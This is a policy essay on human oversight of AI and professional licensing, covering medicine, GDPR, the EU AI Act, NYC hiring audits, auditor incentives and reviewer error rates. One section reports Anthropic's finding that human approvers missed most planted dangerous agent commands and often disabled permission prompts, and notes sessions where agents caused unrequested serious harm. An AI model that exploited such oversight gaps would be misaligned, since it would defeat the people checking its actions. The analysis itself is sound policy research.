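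The American Medical Association (AMA) helped bring autonomous retinal analysis into ordinary practice. The panel it convenes to write American billing codes created a code for the technology that took effect in 2021. AMA policy holds that developers of autonomous systems should bear liability for them, and the maker of IDx-DR, one such system, had accepted that liability. In a 2024 trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues found that everyone offered the AI exam on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor.

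Economic interest can explain some of the difference between this reception and Utah's. Many people with diabetes skip their eye exams, so the device takes little work away from specialists, and it brings them new patients whenever it finds disease. But the quality of the evidence also differed. IDx-DR checks for a single condition, and its maker had to complete a trial before selling it, whereas Utah is collecting its evidence from paying patients.

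Radiologists were less welcoming. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that it was too early for AI to read images without a physician. They wanted more testing and more experience with supervised systems first. The request would protect their members' work, but it also resembles EASA's plan to test smart cockpits with two pilots before considering single-pilot flights. European regulators, however, approved a system called ChestLink in 2022 to report on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

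### Whether licensing improves quality

The professions' best argument builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1963 claim that a sick person usually can't judge whether a treatment is right, even afterward, and so has to trust the doctor. A license guarantees some minimum of training and requires the doctor to put the patient's interests ahead of a sale. Chatbot users have the same difficulty judging quality, and the company that built the chatbot owes them much less.

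Hayne Leland gave the theory a mathematical form in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). In Leland's model, buyers who can't tell good sellers from bad will pay only for average quality, so the best sellers leave the market. A minimum standard can make everyone better off by keeping out the worst sellers. But if the profession sets the standard, it tends to set it too high, because a stricter standard reduces competition and raises the incomes of the profession's members.

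There is evidence that licensing can protect the public and that it can raise practitioners' pay. Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American states and cities that began licensing midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Midwifery had been almost unregulated before those laws. Modern studies generally compare stricter rules with looser ones, and their results are less favorable. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) found that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimated that, in occupations that only some states license, buyers value the added quality, but it offsets only about 80% of the higher prices they pay.

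Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, are the closest human parallel to AI prescribing. Some states let them diagnose and prescribe independently, while others require a physician's supervision. Medical associations have long defended the supervision rules. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16%. It found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums, though both are crude measures of checkup quality.

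Mundinger and colleagues (2000) compared the quality of care by randomly assigning 1,316 patients in New York to a nurse practitioner or a physician for primary care. After six months, the two groups were about equally healthy. That is a short follow-up, though, and most primary care visits are fairly routine.

A better study, from emergency care, supports physicians. In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) studied 44 veterans' emergency departments where the number of nurse practitioners on duty varied from day to day, which made it partly a matter of chance who treated a patient. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer than physicians' patients and had 20% more preventable hospitalizations in the next 30 days. But skill varied widely within each profession. In a random pair of one nurse practitioner and one physician, the nurse practitioner would be more productive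 38% of the time. A license is therefore a useful but not very precise guide to quality.

These studies suggest that requiring a physician for routine primary care adds cost with little measurable benefit, while in emergencies a physician's training seems to matter. The findings apply only partly to AI, because nurse practitioners hold their own licenses and work independently of one another. If one misjudges an interaction between two drugs, a few patients suffer. The same error in a widely used program would affect every patient who takes both drugs, but its developer could correct it everywhere at once.

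### The dentists' board and teeth whitening

Critics also object that practitioners often decide who may compete with them. The Supreme Court considered that problem in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Dentists in the state had been charging substantial fees to whiten teeth when kiosks and salons began to offer the service for less. Dentists complained to the state board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by other dentists.

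State law did not specifically mention teeth whitening, but the board treated it as dentistry. It sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, many of them warning that practicing dentistry without a license is a crime. The businesses left the market. The FTC charged the board with illegally suppressing competition, and the board replied that antitrust law does not apply to a state agency.

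The Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only when it follows a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not be in the same business. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was plainly a state agency and predicted that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners control a board.

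The ruling soon affected technology companies. Texas's medical board had adopted a rule that would generally have required doctors to examine new patients in person before prescribing for them. Teladoc, which sells remote consultations, sued. A federal judge blocked the rule in 2015 and later refused to dismiss the case, finding that the state supervised the board too little. The legislature ended the dispute in 2017 by allowing doctors to treat new patients remotely. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, brought an antitrust suit against North Carolina's state bar a few months after the dental decision. They settled in October 2015, and the terms let LegalZoom operate if a lawyer reviewed its templates.

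A medical board that ordered an AI company to stop might face the same kind of suit. The decision restrains boards, but legislatures can still pass laws like SB 1120 and HB 1806 at a profession's request. It also leaves open whether a board dominated by practitioners is right about safety. Such a board can still act if a disinterested official reviews its reasons, which is a sensible requirement when experts have a stake in the outcome.

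In Utah the state, rather than the medical board, decides whether to stop an AI trial. This avoids having doctors alone judge a trial that could take work from them, but it also left them out until after the launch. Another Utah project will test whether dental hygienists using AI can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive (2026)). Dentists could lose work to hygienists if it succeeds, so a board of dentists would be badly placed to judge the results alone.

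## How companies use and shape human-oversight rules

A company that automates a decision can benefit from having a person review it, even if that person never changes the outcome. Some laws apply only to decisions that software makes alone, so a company can avoid them by adding a reviewer. The reviewer may also take the blame if the decision causes harm. The reviews can cost very little. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials they signed.

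### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

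A company that puts a human in the process beforehand can avoid all of this, as well as a duty to explain the logic of the automated decision. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, describes the word "solely" in Article 22 as a long-standing concern. European data protection authorities tried to close the gap in 2018 with guidelines under which token human involvement does not count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an outsider can seldom check whether a company meets this standard. A regulator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software, and a low rate of disagreement might just mean the software was good.

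### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The clients generally could not explain the score either, because they did not know how SCHUFA produced it.

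The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this arrangement in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges warned that companies could get around Article 22 if the law treated the score only as preparation for the lender's decision. They also read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

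The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a human decision-maker at another company. But as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. A lender whose staff often approved people with low scores might still fall outside Article 22. SCHUFA said after the judgment that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. SCHUFA had an interest in saying so, but a regulator could test the claim by comparing scores with loan decisions.

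In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarifying that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, both objected to the move away from a general ban. Critics tend to overlook that the proposal would give companies less reason to hire token reviewers, because they could automate openly. An appeal to someone who hears the applicant's objections might also be more useful than a reviewer's click of approval before the decision. But a ban also protects the many people who never appeal.

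According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states dropped the change to Article 22. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained that governments were backing away from simplifying the GDPR. The member states announced their common position on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the original Article 22 still applies.

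### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when they should question it. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

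Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical trait. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

The Commission's 2021 draft would have required overseers to be able to "fully understand" a system. Companies objected that this was impossible, and the final law says "properly understand". They were right to object, since a standard that nobody could meet would have encouraged employers to pretend to meet it.

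A more important dispute was over which systems count as high-risk. Industry groups wanted a narrower category, and legislators added an exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only prepare material for a human's assessment. Providers decide whether their own systems qualify. In September 2023 more than 100 civil society groups asked legislators to remove the exemption. Legislators kept it, but providers must document their reasoning, and a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

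The European Trade Union Confederation wanted a separate law on algorithms at work that would keep humans in control. It did not get one, but the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and it lets member states adopt stronger protections for workers. The unions' demands were mostly about how employers use the software, and would have guaranteed few jobs for overseers.

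These oversight requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay to address implementation problems and lighten the regulatory burden, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules took effect. The standards were late, though many of the experts who write them work for the companies that wanted more time.

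The amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now have until December 2, 2027, and those built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 14 therefore has no enforcement record yet.

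### Letting employers decide whether the law applies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if the tool "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

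Two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties. Suppose an employer gives the software's score 30% of the weight, and education and experience 35% each. The software is exempt because its score has the least weight. But if nearly all the applicants have similar degrees and experience, the score still determines who gets an interview.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

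The law was supposed to make hiring software transparent, but Wright and colleagues could not tell which employers were using it or how many were breaking the law. A missing audit might mean that the employer used no such software, had decided that its software was exempt, or was hiding a bad result. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

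*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later count, found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. They covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because some of that software does not score applicants and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

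Companies had lobbied for the narrow definition. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reviewed 46 public comments on the city's proposed rules in *Auditing Work*. Software vendors wanted a narrower scope. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. Unions barely took part. Olson's theory helps explain why, since job applicants are scattered and usually have no union at a company that hasn't hired them.

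Poor enforcement made the problem worse. A state audit in December 2025, summarized in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), found that the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. State auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the right agency.

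The definition does have a reasonable purpose, because it rewards employers for relying less on software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The researchers recommend covering any system that produces a score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer says it uses the result. That would burden some employers who barely look at the score, but an inspector could check whether a system produces one.

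### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how an operator with limited control over a technology can end up protecting the company behind it by taking the blame when it fails. She compared such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that the car part protects the driver, while the operator protects the technology at their own expense. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though an indicator light had led them to think that a stuck-open valve was closed.

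The best-known test of human oversight in self-driving cars came in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software repeatedly reclassified her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software recognized the emergency, it waited another second before responding, a delay Uber had programmed to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

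Uber was relying on its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. She was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

The safety board identified Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

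Elish's idea explains the prosecutions better than it explains the crash. Vasquez had a brake, a steering wheel and a clear duty to watch the road, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision. She had more control than Elish's definition allows. But Uber chose the software, the braking settings and the crew size, and only Vasquez, who chose none of these, faced criminal charges.

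Uber also faced consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family, ended its testing in Arizona and sold its self-driving division to Aurora in 2020. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pennsylvania, it again put two people in each car. A second person in Tempe might have told Vasquez to put the phone away, though Uber had used the second operator mainly to record data.

### Wanting reviewers without a quota

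Companies also have honest reasons to want human review. A company can lose money when nobody checks its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. The payments company Klarna announced the same year that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. No law required this, so, like TWA's decision to hire flight engineers in 1940, it is fairly good evidence that the company found people useful.

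Such incentives work best when the company loses money from its mistakes. An airline that misinforms a passenger may have to compensate them, but an employer whose software wrongly rejects a good applicant usually loses little and may never find out. A reviewer the company uses by choice is therefore more likely to catch errors that cost the company money than errors that harm only outsiders.

The case against fixed headcounts is also reasonable. The number of people a system needs depends on how often it fails and how quickly someone must respond, and both change as the software improves. A quota removes much of the incentive to build a system that needs less help. It can also make supervision worse, as in the study where people watching only three automated vehicles intervened unnecessarily. Aircraft manufacturers, who profited from selling cockpits that needed fewer people, made a similar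 argument for setting crew size by workload.

A company that makes this argument should be willing to let others measure its results. Waymo's industry group opposed a staffing ratio but pointed legislators to a rule on how fast companies must answer emergency crews, and outsiders can check whether companies meet it. The public has much less reason to trust an employer that opposes both a minimum number of reviewers and any disclosure of how often reviewers overrule the software.

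### Who pays the auditor

A law that requires outside audits or evaluations guarantees customers for the firms that provide them. Audit firms that commented on New York's hiring law supported independent audits. They argued, correctly, that independence made audits more trustworthy, but they also stood to sell the audits.

Auditors' interests also affect what they report. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on audits under the law, and two of them said that broader advice on responsible AI was more lucrative than the audits. An auditor who hopes to sell a client advice has a reason not to upset that client. American law prohibits accounting firms from selling many other services to companies whose books they audit, but New York's law only bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the tool. One auditor said the city's guidance was so loose that a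 dishonest auditor could select the data that gave "stellar results". Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits fell below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. Some auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then decided not to publish them, so the good results may partly reflect which audits clients chose to publish.

An experiment in India offers stronger evidence that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of factories in Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories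 then polluted less.

Illinois's SB 315 will create a similar market for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because there are few of these developers, each will be an important client for its auditor. If 12 developers each hired one of six firms, the average firm would have two clients and would lose half its income from these audits if one left.

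Anthropic, one of those developers, circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would not require evaluators to be licensed. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), along with safety advocates' complaint that the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress. A developer benefits from having many evaluators to choose from, because competition lowers the price and some evaluators will be lenient. But a good argument against licensing is that methods for testing advanced AI are still changing, so a license based on today's methods could protect established firms and keep out people with better methods. If those firms helped set the standard, they would have the same incentive as other professions to set it too high.

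The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would change. If a federal law overrode Illinois's audit requirement, auditors would lose guaranteed work and developers would avoid a recurring cost.

Licensing would not by itself solve the problem seen in Gujarat, where the auditors already had government accreditation. A regulator could instead assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have someone else repeat a sample of the tests. Developers would object that outside evaluators might leak their secrets, much as the FAA objected when ALPA asked it to open aircraft certification to outsiders. Confidentiality agreements and secure testing sites could reduce that risk without letting developers choose their own evaluators.

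## Whether human overseers make AI systems safer

A rule requiring people to review an AI system's decisions reduces errors only if the reviewers correct mistakes more often than they overturn correct decisions. Nobody can tell whether they do from the number of reviewers or their qualifications.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system gets a share p of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors, and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

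p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Review therefore reduces errors only if pc > (1 − p)f.

If a system makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 5% (p), it makes 500 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of those errors (c) fixes 200, but if the reviewer also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions (f), that adds 285 errors. The total rises from 500 to 585, or from 5% to 5.85% of decisions. A union could truthfully cite the 200 corrections to defend the reviewer's job, and an employer could truthfully cite the 285 new errors to justify eliminating it.

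The better the system is, the fewer correct decisions a reviewer can afford to overturn. If the reviewer always catches 40% of errors, these are the limits:

| AI's error rate (p) | Highest f at which review does not add errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

If an AI system gets 0.1% of decisions wrong, a reviewer who wrongly overturns one correct decision in 2,000 adds more errors than they fix unless they catch at least half of the system's mistakes. A mandate that made sense for an early system can become harmful as the system improves, even if the reviewers are as good as ever. They would probably get worse, because people tend to miss errors they seldom see.

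This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Suppose the system renews prescriptions, and its only errors are renewals it should have refused. If a wrong renewal does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, which only delays a patient's pills, reviewers prevent 2,000 units of harm by catching 200 wrong renewals and cause 285 units by wrongly refusing 285 others. Review then prevents far more harm than it causes, although it increases the number of errors.

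Human review can also reduce safety when a mistaken override does more harm than an uncorrected system error. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a warning to climb from TCAS, their collision-avoidance system. When an override can cause a collision, even a low rate of mistaken overrides may be too high.

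### Doctors and others working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, mostly AI that predated chatbots. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the person was the stronger of the two and hurt when the AI was. Results were better for creating content than for making decisions, where working together produced losses.

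The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and analyzes new studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working without it, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined score would be at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's scores.

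The gain over unaided people matters to an employer deciding whether to buy AI for its staff. To judge a rule requiring human oversight, we need to compare the AI working with a person to the AI alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Most important, the people in these studies were using AI to do a task, not supervising a system that does the task itself. Still, two sets of experiments with little overlap gave the same result, which is fairly good evidence that adding a person to a strong AI system does not automatically improve it.

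Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The finding was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways, but it suggests that mandates should specify what the human contributes.

In two medical trials, doctors using the chatbot model GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The same group's 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine* tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level it reached alone.

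Later models have done well on harder tests. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a Harvard study that included real cases from a Boston emergency department. In the published results, an OpenAI model gave an exact or very close diagnosis at triage in 67% of those cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, used simulated cases in which the diagnostician had to ask questions and order tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the AI system was right on 83% of 304 complex cases from a medical journal, while physicians were right 36% of the time with reference works and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

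Suppose a doctor reviewed the AI's answers on the complex cases and corrected 36% of its errors, matching the doctors' overall success rate. That is generous, since the cases the AI got wrong are probably harder than average. By the formula above, the doctor would have to overturn fewer than 7.4% of the correct diagnoses to avoid making the results worse. Doctors working alone would have missed most of those diagnoses, so the reviewer would often have to accept an answer they would not have reached. This is easier if the AI explains its reasoning well, because recognizing a good diagnosis can be easier than finding one.

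Microsoft sells AI, and the comparison favored its system in some ways. The physicians worked individually, without the specialists they could normally consult, and the cases were difficult enough to have been published. EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not measwhat happens to patients. The study did not report results for doctors using the system, so it can't show how much a supervising doctor would improve or worsen its performance. Microsoft plans a hospital study that will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones.

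### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence on how many experts an AI-assisted service needs comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

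Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pairs of radiologists without AI, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. False alarms were equally rare in both groups. Earlier results from the same trial showed 44% fewer readings with AI. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include some that the radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

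That difference is about 11 cancers and could easily be chance. But the researchers had set a limit in advance on how much worse the AI group could do before they would call the new method inferior, and they recruited enough women to test it. The 1981 task force on airline crews set no such limit before it declared two pilots "at least as safe" as three. The trial also had a comparison group with the normal two people, which EASA's simulator experiments on flying with one pilot lacked.

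A rule requiring two radiologists to read every scan would have protected their work and, on this evidence, left some cancers undetected for longer. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that screening can do without them. The trial also fits the finding about dividing tasks, because the software sorted the scans so that radiologists could spend more of their time on the suspicious ones.

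### Clicking "approve"

Radiologists can do well with AI overall and still accept its mistakes. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct for 82% and 46%, respectively. Experience reduced automation bias, but even experts often followed a wrong suggestion to a category they probably would not have chosen on their own.

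Training does not seem to remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received correct advice from a chatbot scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73%. The trial was small, and real systems make errors in far fewer than half of cases. But rarer errors would probably make the doctors less suspicious.

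AI agents add another difficulty, because they take many small actions and may ask for permission each time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests were bad.

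Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being studied but not what the study was measuring. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Using both the automated check and the human testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 that the check let through. A human backup is most valuable when people notice what an automated check misses. In this experiment, the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to spot.

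The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk, so the experiment may understate how careful real users are. Anthropic also gains from removing the requests, because an agent that does not have to wait can do more work. It did not report how often the automated check blocked safe commands, so the calculation is incomplete for the check, as it is for the human.

Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier jobs.

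Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but people seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. When the small ones become annoying, people avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the software not to ask again about commands. A law requiring a human to approve every action would therefore produce many approvals but little oversight. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

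### Checking 27 hours of work

Reading one command takes seconds, but agents now also deliver large finished projects. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for the best public models, mostly for software tasks. It was about one hour in March 2025.

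On tasks of that length, the model fails the other half of the time, and someone has to work out which results are failures. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on 27 hours of work has less than 1% of the time a skilled person would have spent doing it. The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could change METR's task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the true figure were 12 hours, the reviewer would have only about 2% of the time.

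Programmers can use automated tests to check much of the work AI does for them. Models are weaker at work that has no such test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human review is therefore most valuable for tasks that depend on judgment. It also takes the most time for these tasks, because the reviewer may need to understand the problem about as well as someone doing the work themselves.

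If a proper review takes a quarter as long as the original task, a 27-hour project needs almost seven hours of review, and one reviewer can check about six a week. METR estimates that task lengths double every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks would be about ten times as long after a year, and each review would take more than a week and a half. Employers would have to hire many more reviewers, find better automated checks or accept shallower reviews. A mandate that only requires "human review" lets them choose shallower reviews, which cost the least.

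### Green's case against oversight rules

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that many oversight rules do harm beyond the errors that reviewers miss. Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some emphasized officials' discretion to depart from its advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can seldom do what any of these rules expect of them. For example, police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and so jailed more people.

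Green also doubts that explaining an algorithm's output helps people oversee it, since explanations can make people trust bad advice more. More recently, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance more when it explained its answers. But average performance can improve because people follow good advice more often, even if they get no better at spotting bad advice, which is an overseer's job.

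Green also argues that the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt software that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's score predicting whether a defendant would commit more crimes, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be accurate and fair, which was the court's original worry.

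Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, the decision to buy and use the system surely mattered more than one detective's carelessness.

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to explain why the decision is suitable for an algorithm, show that the algorithm is reliable, and provide experimental evidence that agency staff can oversee it. Without good evidence, oversight would be presumed not to work. Researchers could start with inexpensive tests on members of the public, then test the officials who would oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the written justification, and the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used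 the algorithm.

This would give agencies much less reason to use token reviewers. Many existing rules let an agency make a doubtful system lawful by adding a person, but under Green's rules, an agency that could not show that the person helped would usually have to leave the decision to people alone. Green would still let well-tested software do most or all of the work for decisions that follow fixed rules and need little discretion.

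The proposal's weakness is that it would not require people deciding alone to pass the same test. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If an agency rejects a good program because its overseers performed badly in a trial, the public may get worse decisions. Officials whose jobs the program threatened would also have an interest in demanding proof that nobody could supply. A fairer rule would test people alone, software alone and the two together on the same cases.

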